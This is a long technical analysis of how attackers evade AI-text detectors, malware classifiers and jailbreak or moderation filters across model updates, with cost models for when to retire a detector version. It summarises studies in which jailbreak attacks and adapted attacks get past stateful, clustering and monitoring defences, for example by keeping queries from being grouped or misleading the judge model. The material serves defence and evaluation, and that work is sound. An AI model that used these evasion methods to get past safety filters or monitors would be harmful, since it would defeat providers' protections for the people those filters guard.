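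Evasion also harms people who never use such a program. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which 1,000 are machine-written. The detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,000 honest essays. It therefore makes 900 correct flags and 90 wrong ones, so 9% of the flagged students are innocent. If rewriting becomes common and the detector catches only 20% of the machine-written essays, it makes 200 correct flags and still 90 wrong ones. Then 31% of the flagged students are innocent, although the false positive rate hasn't changed.

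The detector's vendor can respond by collecting rewritten essays and training a new version on them. To find out whether this worked, a tester would run the same rewritten essays through both versions, with the thresholds set so that each flags the same share of recent human writing. Otherwise, a version that flagged more of everything would look like an improvement. The tester would also need essays rewritten after the program's makers had adjusted it to the new version, because the old essays show only whether earlier evasions still work.

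Running the essays through other companies' detectors would help explain the result. If the essays pass only the detector the program's makers targeted, the program probably exploits that detector's quirks, and retraining the detector may remove them. If they pass most detectors, the program may have made the text more like human writing in general, and a new version of the detector trained the same way would probably miss much of it too.

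## Whether a new version undoes the attackers' work

Suppose a company rewrites AI-generated essays to get them past a detector, and the detector's vendor releases a new version trained on rewritten essays. The update undoes the company's work only if the old rewrites stop passing and the company needs a long time to find new ones that pass. The vendor has to measure these two effects separately, because even if an update blocks every old rewrite, the company may need less than a day to find new ones that pass.

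### Counting what survives

Transfer is the continued success of an evasion found on one version when somebody tries it on another. The transfer rate, written τ (tau), is the share of evasions on the old version that still work on the new one:

τ = (evasions that work on both versions) / (evasions that work on the old version).

Suppose a provider has 1,100 harmful inputs on file. The old version caught 1,000 of them and missed 100. The provider runs all of them through the new version.

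| Inputs | New version catches | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 that the old version missed | 65 | 35 |
| 1,000 that the old version caught | 970 | 30 |

Of the 100 evasions, 35 still work, so τ is 0.35. The 30 inputs in the bottom right cell are security regressions, which don't affect τ because they weren't evasions before the update. An attacker who kept only the inputs that worked before the update now has 35 working evasions, while one who also resends old failures has 65.

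The detection rate rises from 91% to 94%, but it doesn't show how many of the 65 misses are surviving evasions and how many are regressions. The rate would be the same with five surviving evasions and 60 regressions. In that case, the update would have stopped most of the attackers' collected evasions from working, but it would have helped anyone who retried material the old version had blocked.

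Attackers can also keep much of their ability to evade detection when τ is low. If each evasion has a 35% chance of surviving, independently of the others, an attacker with five evasions has an 88% chance that at least one still works. The chance is lower if all five exploit the same weakness, because they tend to survive or fail together. τ also counts all evasions equally. Even with a τ of 0.01, most customers could still evade detection if the one surviving evasion is the rewriting program they use.

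### Chat models across versions

Much of the evidence on attacks across versions comes from chat models that are themselves trained to refuse harmful requests. Attacks may transfer at different rates between versions of a detector.

In earlier tests of chat models across updates, hand-written jailbreaks tended to become less effective, while attacks newly generated for each version kept working. Those models are now old, but the difference between reusing an old attack and generating a new one still matters.

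Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *REPRO*, tested a program that evolves jailbreak prompts. They report that prompts found for earlier versions of a model, such as Grok-2, often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 "with minimal adaptation". This observation can't be used to estimate τ, because they did not measure how often this happened and a prompt that needs adapting has not strictly transferred.

Their other results show that an update disabling every stored prompt would have set this attacker back only slightly. In the 211 test cases with query logs, the program needed a median of 24 queries to the target model. It usually started with some attacks that had worked before, which probably helped. But in a separate test without these old attacks, it still succeeded within 100 rounds on all 50 harmful requests to GPT-4o mini and on 49 of 50 to Llama 3.3 70B.

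The program stopped as soon as a judge model classified a reply as harmful, so its success rates depend on that judge. The judge doesn't seem to have classified replies as harmful too readily. In a check of 365 replies, its labels differed from GPT-4's on 60, and in 54 of those GPT-4 classified the reply as harmful and the judge did not.

An update can also make a model easier to attack. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, its successor Fable 5.1, and the older Opus 4.8 on the same 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply harmful.

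| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, which revises prompts after each reply | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Persuasive rewording, one attempt | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Both of these combined | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Fixed disguises, such as encodings | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

Fable 5.1 did worse overall than Fable 5, the model it replaced, but not on every topic. The success rate of tree search on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% with Fable 5 to 5.5% with Fable 5.1, while the success rate of persuasion on requests about crime and economic harm rose from 0.5% to 15.7%.

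Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the overall rise. Fable 5 also left 44% of the attack prompts unanswered, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1. Among prompts that got an answer, tree search succeeded 9.7% of the time with Fable 5 and 12.1% with Fable 5.1, a much smaller difference. For persuasion, the rates were 0.7% and 9.5%, so answering more often does not explain Fable 5.1's greater weakness to persuasion.

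Franco ran the tree search and the persuasion attack separately for each model, so those results give no τ. The fixed disguises give a rough upper limit. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 each faced the same requests in the same six disguises, 46,956 attempts in all. Of these, 80 worked on Opus 4.8 and 17 on Fable 5. Even if all 17 were among the 80, only 21% of the attacks that worked on Opus 4.8 would have carried over to Fable 5. Chat models vary their replies, so some of the 80 might also have failed on a second try with Opus 4.8. Still, the result resembles the older pattern, since fixed prompts mostly stopped working while tree search kept finding harmful replies.

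### Replaying evasions on a retrained detector

The most direct measurement of τ on part of a working detection system comes from Magika, Gmail's file-type model. Nasr and colleagues' ten-byte evasions worked about 90% of the time on the original model and 35% of the time on a copy they had retrained. If both percentages refer to all the files, at most 35 of every 90 successful evasions carried over, so τ is at most 0.39. Retraining by the same method disabled most of these evasions, even though the new training included none of them.

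Attackers who expect an update can raise τ by changing more bytes or by building evasions against several substitute models at once. A provider who measures τ on evasions from attackers who took no such precautions will underestimate it for those who did.

A vendor that has collected evasions can also train the new version to catch them. *Mal-D2GAN* (2025) compares three programs that learn to disguise malware from simple detectors. One of the detectors was a random forest, which combines the verdicts of many decision trees. After five rounds of retraining on collected evasions, it caught all the old evasions. The attackers then retrained their programs against the updated detector.

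| Disguising program | Old evasions caught by the updated detector | New evasions caught after the program adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Mal-D2GAN | 100% | 0.29% |
| MalGAN | 100% | 16.96% |
| Mal-LSGAN | 100% | 100% |

The update stopped one attacker completely but gave almost no lasting protection against another. A vendor that tested only the old evasions would have seen a perfect result against all three programs, because τ on those evasions was zero. The researchers had more reason to tune Mal-D2GAN than its rivals, since their paper introduces it, but even the older MalGAN got most of its new evasions through.

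Even if a new detector version blocks every input that used to work, the attacker can still know how to make more. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested this on Android malware in *REPLICANT*. Their program adds pieces of harmless code to a malicious app and decides when to try the result on the detector, which returns only a verdict. They trained the program on one detector and used it against another, in 1,764 combinations of classifier type, app features and training year.

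Reusing the program's learned strategy succeeded 82% more often than resending the disguised apps that had fooled the first detector, an increase that would turn a 40% success rate into about 73%. τ counts only surviving inputs, so it does not reflect this advantage.

The combinations most like routine retraining used the same type of classifier, the same features and apps from the same year, but different individual apps. The strategy was limited to 20 queries per app. It succeeded on 96.6% of malicious apps in these combinations, with an average of 3.6 queries, and on 78.8% across all combinations, with an average of 7.4.

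Much of this success required no knowledge gained from the first detector. A version of the program that chose its changes at random succeeded on 59.4% of apps across all combinations. Updating a detector does little good if the new one is so weak that an attacker who learned nothing from the old one can also evade it.

McFadden and colleagues also retrained detectors on the program's evasions, in 15 rounds with a fresh attacker each time. This cut the attackers' success rate to below 17%, even when they could see the detector's scores. When the detector was trained on evasions from an older attack instead, it was more than five times as vulnerable to the new one. The protection also weakened when attackers could use new kinds of harmless code that the training had not covered. A vendor that trains only on the evasions it happens to collect may therefore get a detector that resists only the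 less capable attackers.

### What an update lets back in

A negative flip is an input that the old version classified correctly and the new version gets wrong. If the input is malicious, the flip is a security regression. A positive flip is a corrected error. Each flip rate is the number of flips of that kind divided by the number of inputs tested, and the change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate. In the example with 1,100 inputs, the positive flip rate is 5.9% and the negative flip rate is 2.7%, so accuracy rises by 3.2 percentage points.

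Training usually minimises the average error, so a new version can misclassify files that the old one classified correctly. This problem is worse if the vendor trains only on recent files, which vendors often have to do because there is so much new malware. The testing institute AV-TEST alone registers about 450,000 new samples a day.

In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025), Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues updated detectors with successive three-month batches of apps. After each update, they tested the detector on apps from the current and all earlier batches. The table shows average results for a small neural network on two datasets, ELSA and TESSERACT. The last column gives newly missed malware as a share of all malware tested.

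| Dataset | Training for each update | Malware caught | Malware newly missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELSA | New apps only | 84.0% | 3.17% |
| ELSA | New apps, with a penalty for changes | 83.7% | 1.05% |
| ELSA | All apps so far | 87.1% | 1.16% |
| TESSERACT | New apps only | 84.9% | 2.92% |
| TESSERACT | New apps, with a penalty for changes | 81.3% | 1.75% |
| TESSERACT | All apps so far | 92.3% | 0.54% |

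With other detectors and training methods, newly missed malware reached 6% to 7%. Nobody had altered these apps to fool the detector. An attacker could exploit such regressions by keeping old malware and trying it again after each update. Exact copies would usually still match a signature, but slightly changed ones might not. Ghiani and colleagues point out that a few families of Android malware stay common for years and keep producing such variants.

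The penalty discourages the new version from giving different scores from the old one. For each training input it adds

λ × (α + β × c) × ½ × d²

to the usual training error. Here d is the distance between the two versions' scores, and c is 1 if the old version was right and 0 if it was wrong. The number λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Ghiani and colleagues used α = 1 and β = 0.5, so the penalty was one and a half times as strong on inputs that the old version had classified correctly.

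The penalty reduced newly missed malware by about two-thirds on ELSA and two-fifths on TESSERACT. But on TESSERACT it raised the share of malware missed from 15.1% to 18.7%. Malware that the old version never caught doesn't count as newly missed, so a vendor could lower its regression rate by making the detector worse overall. Training on all the apps so far gave the best detection on both datasets. On TESSERACT it also gave by far the fewest regressions, so the penalty is mainly useful to vendors that lack the resources to retrain on everything.

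The penalty could also keep old evasions working. With α = 1, it pulls the new version's scores towards the old version's, even where the old version was wrong. Two versions that score inputs more alike will probably share more weaknesses. Ghiani and colleagues did not test this, so a vendor that uses such a penalty should check whether τ has risen.

Regression can affect resistance to attack as well as ordinary accuracy. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) compared seven image classifiers trained to resist attacks. They ran new attacks against each model and looked for images on which every attack failed against the old model but at least one succeeded against the new one. When the new model was more robust on average than the old one, this happened for roughly 2% to 6% of images.

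In one such replacement, the share of images on which an attack succeeded fell only from 41.55% to 40.65%. But 126 of the 2,000 test images (6.3%) became vulnerable, while 144 (7.2%) stopped being vulnerable. An attacker who needs a particular image to pass may therefore be better off, even though the average attacker is slightly worse off.

In the same replacement, penalising only ordinary negative flips cut them from 3.34% to 1.20% but raised the attack success rate to 66.1%. The extra training contained no attacked images, so the model lost much of the resistance to attacks it had learned. Angioni and colleagues proposed a version of the penalty that uses attacked images. It avoided this loss, but its effect on the share of images that lost protection was small and uneven. For example, that share fell from 5.40% to 4.55% in one replacement and rose from 4.00% to 5.00% in another.

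McFadden and colleagues saw something similar when they updated malware detectors that they had already trained to resist attacks. Updating the detectors on newly labelled apps, the usual way to deal with concept drift, restored their accuracy on recent malware but weakened their resistance to deliberate evasion. Adding a round of training against attacks to each update preserved both accuracy and resistance.

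Another way to avoid regressions is to keep the old detector and add a second one behind it. *Phantomware* (2026) describes an existing second detector, EXE-scanner, which its developers trained only on evasions. It checks files the main detector didn't flag, and it raised the detection rate from 91% to over 97%. Since the main detector still flags everything it flagged before, the addition can't cause security regressions. But the two detectors' false positives add up, so if each wrongly flags 1% of harmless files, the pair could flag up to 2%.

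### Versions trained to differ

A provider can also try to lower τ. In *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024) consider a company whose image classifier has leaked. The attacker can study the leaked version in full and prepare altered images offline. The company wants a replacement that those images won't fool, without collecting new training data or changing the model's structure.

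Their theory starts from a model's vulnerable region, which is the set of inputs that an attacker can push across the model's boundary with a change of limited size. An attack transfers between two models if its input lies in the vulnerable regions of both. For two simple models with straight boundaries, the company can tilt the boundaries in opposite directions so that the regions don't overlap and no attack transfers. Each further version makes overlap harder to avoid. In one worked example, the upper limit on transfer is zero for two versions, 0.17 for four and 0.40 for eight.

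For neural networks, Ding and colleagues added artificial images to the training data of a class they wanted to protect. The images are unrelated to the task, but the model has to learn features that recognise them. Different artificial images lead to different features, and so to different weaknesses. They trained 50 candidate models for each task and picked eight in sequence, each time choosing the candidate that best resisted attacks built from all the versions already picked.

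| Task | Accuracy of the original model | Average accuracy of the candidates | Average τ from one leaked version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | 92.1% | 91.4% | 19% |
| Classifying skin lesions | 88.7% | 90.5% | 13% |
| Recognising faces | 98.9% | 98.6% | 2% |

The rates in the last column are true values of τ, because the attacker sent only images that had worked on the leaked version. The candidates were about as accurate as the original model, so users would have lost little ordinary performance. But Ding and colleagues did not report how many individual verdicts changed between versions, and versions trained to have different weaknesses could produce more negative flips.

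The protection was much weaker if every earlier version had leaked. An attacker who had the first seven object-recognition models succeeded against the eighth 75.2% of the time. Adding a filter that looked for attacks built from the earlier versions reduced this to 22.5%. If attackers regularly obtain retired versions, frequent replacement gives them more versions to work from, and each new version protects less than the one before.

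The experiment also assumed that the company notices the leak and that the attacker can't query the replacement. People who probe a public detector can usually query the new version too, so a low τ would only force them to search again. The attacks also had to make the model choose a particular wrong category, and such attacks are hard to carry over to a new model when there are 1,283 faces to choose from. A detector has only two verdicts, so the 2% for faces is probably too optimistic for detectors. Training the 50 candidates took about 50 times as long as training one model by the same method, so the researchers did not test the approach on larger image collections.

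### When replacement is worth the disruption

Replacing a detector is most useful against attackers who spent a long time finding inputs that barely pass. Even ordinary retraining may stop most of these inputs from working, as it did with Magika, and the attackers then have to repeat the search. An attacker who needed 261 days to find the cheapest way past a spam filter could lose that work.

An attacker with a reusable method loses much less from an update, unless it removes the weakness the method exploits. For example, retraining Cylance's antivirus model from new random weights alone might have left its bias towards video-game text in place, while removing the easily manipulated features had a better chance of stopping variations on the trick.

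None of the studies measured τ between successive releases of a commercial moderation service or AI-text detector, so providers have to measure it themselves. They can set both versions to the same false positive rate, then run known evasions through the new version to get τ and previously caught inputs to count regressions. Both results can help them decide how long to keep a version in service, but they cover only inputs that already exist.

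The provider also has to let testers attack both versions from scratch with the same budget. A new version of a prompt-injection filter might block every old injection, but if a fresh search still took only a few dozen queries, as successful searches typically did against PIGuard, attackers could have working injections again the same afternoon.

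## Slowing attackers while a version stays in service

A provider can make a detector harder to probe without replacing it. In the earlier example, attackers who made 1,000 blind attempts a day had a break rate of 0.01 and about an 83% chance of finding an evasion within 180 days. If some measure leaves them only 100 useful queries a day, the break rate falls to 0.001 and the chance to about 16%. A systematic search would take ten times as long, so a spam-filter search that took 261 days would take more than seven years.

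These figures assume that attackers can't make up for the lost queries. With a limit of 100 queries a day per account, they can do so by opening more accounts.

| Accounts | Queries a day | Break rate per day | Chance of an evasion within 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.001 | 16% |
| 2 | 200 | 0.002 | 30% |
| 5 | 500 | 0.005 | 59% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 83% |

### Limits, identity checks and bans

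A query limit has to be high enough for large honest customers. A news site with 10,000 comments a day needs at least 10,000 queries a day. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, noted that Google's image-recognition service allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute, or about 2.6 million a day. At that rate, the label-only attack on InceptionV3, which took a median of 2.7 million queries, would take just over a day. A provider can give new accounts a low limit and raise it for customers it knows, but small customers then have to wait or prove who they are.

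Identity checks, such as asking for a phone number or payment card, make each extra account more expensive. They also take up honest users' time, reduce their privacy, and shut out people who have neither a phone number nor a card. They don't stop attackers who can get accounts in bulk. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) assumes that attackers have many accounts and internet addresses, and cites measurements showing that this is common in online attacks.

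Bans make extra accounts much less useful. Under a daily limit, an attacker can keep using the same ten accounts while the version is available, making all 180,000 attempts in the example over 180 days. If the provider bans each account after 50 attempts, the attacker needs 3,600 accounts to make as many attempts. At a dollar per account, this raises the attacker's cost from $10 to $3,600.

The provider still has to decide what to ban people for, since honest customers of a moderation service also send it harmful content. The order and similarity of the queries may reveal an attacker.

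### Runs of similar queries

Most automated searches send long runs of slightly different inputs. A stateful defence stores past queries and reacts when a new one is too similar to any of them.

Chen and colleagues built the first defence of this kind against evasion attacks on image classifiers. It keeps a separate history for each account and measures the average distance between a new image and its 50 nearest neighbours in that history. If the distance is too small, it raises an alarm and the provider closes the account. Two standard attacks triggered an average of 288 and 6,377 alarms per successful image. The researchers' best adapted attack disguised its queries and succeeded 76% of the time, with 97 alarms per success, so an attacker would need about 97 accounts for each image. An attacker with a single account could avoid a ban by waiting for the provider to delete old queries. If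 the provider kept queries for 100 hours, each image would take about 9,700 hours, or 404 days.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the system would flag 0.1% of ordinary images. At that rate, a customer who sent 10,000 images could be flagged about ten times, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real service might need a lower rate. Some customers would be flagged much more often. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that a series of stills from a security camera can look like an attack.

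Faster attacks soon weakened the defence. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, ran six attacks against it, and each succeeded at least 98% of the time using between 2 and 21 accounts. The fastest needed 67 queries on average, and the defence can't react until it has seen 50. Some of these attacks were easier than the earlier ones because any wrong label counted as a success. But someone evading a detector also needs only a wrong label, and even the attacks that had to produce a specific wrong label needed no more than 21 accounts.

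Blacklight, which Li and colleagues built, keeps one query history for all accounts, so attackers gain nothing by splitting their queries among accounts. It rejects similar queries instead of banning anyone. It detected most attacks within two to six queries and reduced their success rate to 0%, even when attackers continued after detection. The provider has to clear the history every day or two to save space. According to Feng and colleagues, Blacklight's developers estimated that an attacker who waited for a daily reset each time would need about three years, which is longer than OpenAI's current moderation model has been available.

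But an attacker can also learn from each rejection that a query was too similar to an earlier one. Feng and colleagues used this information to adapt the six attacks, without knowing which defence they faced. The table shows the most successful of the six against three systems that reject queries.

| System | What it protected | Best unmodified attack | Best adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | Image classifier | 0% | 100% |
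| PIHA | Image classifier | 39% | 100% |
| IIoT-SDA | Malware classifier | 91% | 100% |

Blacklight still slowed the attackers, but not by much. One attack on small images needed about 900 queries without a defence and 1,500 with Blacklight. The same proportional slowdown in the worked example would lower the chance of an evasion within 180 days only from 83% to 66%. At commercial prices, the extra queries cost at most about $18 per image. A stricter similarity threshold raised Blacklight's false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

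The pattern was similar for text. Blacklight reduced the success rate of a word-substitution attack on a film-review classifier from 100% to 0%. An adapted attack raised it back to 78% but had to change a fifth of the words. Rejecting near-duplicates is also less practical for text than for photographs, because a comment filter needs to score common comments such as "Great article!" every time they appear.

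*MalProtect* (2023) reports better results for malware classifiers. Attackers evaded it at most about 18% of the time, compared with 60% or more in most cases for earlier stateful defences. But the attacker in that test chose at random which features of the malware to alter, and *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) argues that only a properly adaptive attacker gives a reliable measure of such a defence. The results for Blacklight support this argument.

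### Grouping text by meaning across accounts

A defence for chatbots has to recognise reworded versions of the same request across accounts. It can't treat similarity as proof of an attack, because many ordinary people ask similar questions.

In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) tested a system that judges each query separately with a classifier and also sorts all users' queries into clusters by meaning. Once a cluster has five queries, a language model reviews a sample of them together. If it judges the group harmful, the system blocks every later query in that cluster. The attacker then sees only blocks, which provide no feedback to guide the search for a working jailbreak.

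The researchers tested attacks on 35 harmful requests, and the attackers saw only whether the system blocked each query. Against the single-query classifier, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack, succeeded on 77% of the requests, and an older attack, PAIR, succeeded on 80%. Clustering reduced these rates to 0% and 9%.

Then the researchers adapted both attacks. One adaptation kept the system from grouping the attack's queries, and succeeded on 97% of requests with Boundary Point Jailbreaking and on all of them with PAIR. Another misled the language model that judges the clusters, and succeeded on every request with both attacks. These rates reflect a bad case for the defender. For the first adaptation, the attacker's copy of the clustering used the defender's exact settings. Sabolić and colleagues also counted an attack as successful once the harmful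 request got past the defence, without checking whether a chatbot would have given a useful answer.

The system can hurt honest users even if no attack gets through. Attackers can make it block a harmless topic, such as machine learning, so that everyone who asks about that topic gets a refusal. A provider facing this attack may have to switch the defence off.

Clustering can also help against people who split a harmful task among several accounts so that each conversation looks innocent. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that a clustering monitor detected more of these attacks, and detected them earlier, than a comparable monitor that looked at one conversation at a time. The clustering monitor added almost no delay for most traffic. An attacker who worked hard to disguise the tasks could still hide evidence and complete part of the work.

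Attackers who spread their queries over many accounts are harder to detect on a large service. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) studies attackers who use 50 accounts, each sending no more queries than a typical user. These made up between 14% and 50% of all accounts in its test data, but they would make up only 0.05% on a service with 100,000 accounts, so a monitor that works in a test of this size could easily fail in production. Monitoring across accounts also requires the provider to keep and compare everyone's queries, which some customers will not accept for private messages or confidential documents.

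### Hiding or distorting the answers

Hiding scores can slow an attacker. In the attacks on InceptionV3, an attacker who saw only the top category needed more than 200 times as many queries as one who saw all the probabilities. But customers need scores to set their own thresholds and to keep useful records of borderline decisions. A provider could show scores only to customers it has checked, but one dishonest or careless customer could leak them. Some attacks also need only the verdict, including both that Sabolić and colleagues ran.

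Some defences distort the score without changing the verdict. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) compared several of these with a defence that adds random noise to each input. They took 1,000 images that the classifier WideResNet-50 normally gets right and attacked them with a standard score-based attack and three variants designed to cope with misleading scores, using up to 2,500 queries per image. The table shows the share of images that the classifier still got right.

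| Defence | No attack | Standard attack | Most damaging of the four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Random noise on the input | 95.8% | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| AAA, linear version | 100% | 73.4% | 22.2% |
| AAA, wave version | 100% | 52.4% | 36.8% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 100% | 72.3% | 60.9% |

Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) changes the score so that an attacker who is making progress often appears to be doing worse. Its linear version did best against the standard attack, but it did worse than every other defence in the table once attackers allowed for the possibility that the scores were reversed.

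The Dashed Line Defense makes the reported score jump between two levels as the true score changes. A better attempt gets a better score on one level and a worse score on the other. The attacker can't tell which level a result comes from, so reversing direction doesn't help. The most damaging variant of the attack, a search that sometimes accepts an apparently worse result, left 60.9% of images correctly classified with the defence and 58.1% without it. The defence therefore worked mainly by forcing attackers to use a slower search, and a budget of 2,500 queries per image is too small to show how long that would delay them.

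Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the defence does not affect attackers who ignore the scores, because it never changes a verdict. It does put customers who use their own thresholds at a disadvantage, because the scores they receive are deliberately wrong, and stronger protection requires larger distortions.

Random noise changed the classifier's answer on 4.2% of ordinary images, and an attacker can average much of it away by repeating queries. Making the verdict itself random is worse. If a detector passes a harmful message 5% of the time by chance, the sender needs only about 20 tries on average to get it through. Feng and colleagues similarly warn that answering suspicious queries with random labels could let an unaltered image through.

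Randomness is safer in the timing of a ban. If the provider waits a random time after an alarm before closing the account, the attacker can't tell which query triggered the ban. Chen and colleagues describe a schedule that hides most of this information and gives the attacker at most 10% more queries.

### Watching the scores for sudden changes

A provider can also monitor the detector's scores without looking at who sent what. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) compared the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a sample from normal operation. The monitor measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and raises an alarm if the gap is large enough. For example, if 90% of normal scores are below 0.1 but only 60% of recent ones are, the gap at that point is 0.3.

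The monitor gave a valid alarm in 694 of 800 simulated runs, after an average of about 40 inputs with the shorter window. But in these runs the traffic switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. When only part of the traffic changed, that part had to be about 20% of the total for the monitor to detect the change 80% of the time. In a simulation, a method that adds up small deviations over time could detect a 4% change. The worked example's 1,000 attack attempts a day would be 0.1% of the traffic on a service that handles a million requests a day.

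Successful evasions are especially hard to see this way because the detector gives them the same low scores as harmless text. Leong sent the monitor a stream based on 22 inputs that fooled a small classifier called DeBERTa, and the monitor failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs. Its false alarm rate also rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the harmless prompts included more code, fiction and long conversations than the calibration sample. Recalibrating on representative traffic brought the rate down to 2.6%.

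Leong also attacked DeBERTa directly. Prepared jailbreak templates succeeded 1% of the time. Rewording each prompt, with DeBERTa's score visible after every attempt, succeeded on only one of 30 prompts. An attacker with access to the classifier's weights succeeded on 47 of 100.

The iterative attacker had only 20 attempts per prompt, which may explain why it failed when attacks on other filters succeeded quickly. The original plan was 100 attempts on each of 100 prompts. PAIR, the attack on which Leong modelled this one, succeeded on 80% of requests in Sabolić and colleagues' study, but it had 9,600 queries per request and faced a different classifier. Leong's attacker still found one evasion in 600 queries. At that rate, someone using OpenAI's full free allowance of 5,000 queries a day would find about eight evasions daily. A single success is too few for a firm estimate, but the test result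 is not evidence that DeBERTa would withstand months of probing.

Comparing the detector with a second classifier worked better than watching the scores. Of 49 inputs that got past DeBERTa in the attack using its weights, 37 were flagged because Llama Guard's score differed enough from DeBERTa's, and 46 were flagged by the same comparison with another classifier. The two comparisons together flagged 48. Each used a threshold that 5% of clean inputs would exceed, so using both could raise false alarms on up to 10% of clean inputs. If the provider blocks inputs based on this comparison, attackers can probe both classifiers as one system. Only alerting staff would reveal nothing to attackers, but the harmful input would already have passed.

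### Copies outside the provider's reach

All these measures work only if queries pass through the provider's servers. An attacker who has downloaded a classifier's weights can bypass every one of these measures, read the exact scores before any distortion, and remove any added noise. Chen and colleagues state that their defence requires a secret model and can't detect computation the attacker does offline.

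A malware scanner on the attacker's own machine is almost as exposed, even if the vendor keeps the model's design secret. The vendor can build a query limit into the program, but the attacker can reset the counter, run several copies or, like the operators of Scan4You, stop the program from reporting back.

The vendor can regain some control by keeping a different detector on its own servers. Leong took 50 inputs that had evaded DeBERTa and tried them on Llama Guard, and none evaded it. An attacker who has only the shipped detector would have to query the server to learn how to evade the one there, and the vendor could limit, log and compare those queries. Customers' machines would need a connection for the extra check, and the vendor would see files that some customers would rather keep private.

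## Calculating how long to keep a version

Query limits and monitoring slow attackers, but the chance that someone finds an evasion still grows with every month a version stays available. The provider therefore has to decide when to retire each version. Engineers make a similar decision about when to replace machine parts, and the provider can adapt their methods to detectors.

Under an age replacement policy, an engineer replaces a part when it fails or when it reaches a set age, whichever comes first (Barlow and Proschan, *Mathematical Theory of Reliability*, 1965). Mazzuchi, van Noortwijk and Kallen point out in *Maintenance Optimization* (2007) that replacing a working part makes sense only if its failure rate rises with age. A part with a constant failure rate is as good as new for as long as it works. By this argument, a provider whose detector has a constant break rate should never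 replace it on a schedule.

But the argument depends on somebody noticing each failure immediately, and only the attackers may know that a detector has failed. Nakagawa's *A summary of block replacement policies* (1979) analyses a policy for parts whose failures are not discovered until the next planned replacement. Scheduled replacement can then be worthwhile even at a constant failure rate, because it removes parts that have failed unnoticed.

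### The average daily cost

Call a version broken once attackers have an evasion they can reuse. The model needs four inputs:

- C is the cost of one replacement, to the provider and its customers together.
- b is the loss per day while a broken version is in service.
- λ is the break rate per day.
- τ is the probability that a new version is already broken when it enters service.

The examples use invented amounts. Suppose the provider spends $30,000 to train and test a new version, and 200 customers each spend $300 to reset their thresholds. The cost of one replacement, C, is then $90,000. Suppose also that a broken version causes $2,000 of harm a day, so 45 days with a broken version cost as much as one replacement.

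If a version starts unbroken and stays in service for W days, it remains unbroken for an average of (1 − e^(−λW))/λ of them. The average daily cost is therefore

A(W) = (C + b × [W − (1 − τ)(1 − e^(−λW))/λ]) / W.

The table shows how this cost changes with the service life if λ is 0.01 and τ is zero.

| Service life in days | Replacement cost per day | Expected loss per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
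| 30 | $3,000 | $272 | $3,272 |
| 90 | $1,000 | $681 | $1,681 |
| 152 | $592 | $972 | $1,564 |
| 250 | $360 | $1,266 | $1,626 |
| 641 | $140 | $1,689 | $1,829 |

Replacing the detector every month costs more than never replacing it and losing $2,000 a day to a permanently broken version. Keeping it for 641 days, as OpenAI did with text-moderation-007, costs 17% more than the best schedule. Any service life between 100 and 250 days costs within 5% of the minimum.

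To find the minimum, consider keeping the version one more day. The expected loss that day is b times the probability that the version is already broken, or b[1 − (1 − τ)e^(−λW)]. The extra day is worthwhile as long as this is less than the average daily cost, so the best service life is the one at which the two are equal. Setting them equal and rearranging gives

(1 − τ)(b/λ)[1 − e^(−λW)(1 + λW)] = C.

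As W increases, the left side rises from zero towards a limit of (1 − τ)b/λ. If C is at least as large as this limit, the equation has no solution and scheduled replacement is never worthwhile. When τ is zero, this is Nakagawa's condition for an unnoticed failure.

### Fast and slow attackers

The next table gives the best schedule for several break rates, still with τ at zero.

| Break rate per day | Best service life in days | Chance that the version is broken by then | Cost per day |
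|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 335 | 28% | $569 |
| 0.005 | 179 | 59% | $1,181 |
| 0.01 | 152 | 78% | $1,564 |
| 0.02 | 194 | 98% | $1,959 |
| Above 0.022 | No scheduled replacement | – | $2,000 |

At a break rate of 0.005, a version lasts 200 days on average before it breaks. The provider can keep it for 179 days because it will probably work for most of that time. Doubling the rate to 0.01 makes unnoticed breaks more common, so it is better to replace the version sooner, after 152 days.

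At 0.02 the best service life gets longer again. A new version now lasts only 50 days on average, so it saves at most $100,000 in losses, and it costs $90,000. Replacement pays for itself only if the provider gets nearly all the working days out of each version before paying for the next, so the provider waits until the old version is almost certainly broken. Even then, the schedule saves only $41 a day compared with never replacing the detector.

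Above about 0.022, a new version lasts less than 45 days on average and prevents less than $90,000 of harm. It then costs more than it saves, however long the provider waits. The provider then needs a stronger detector or a cheaper way to replace it.

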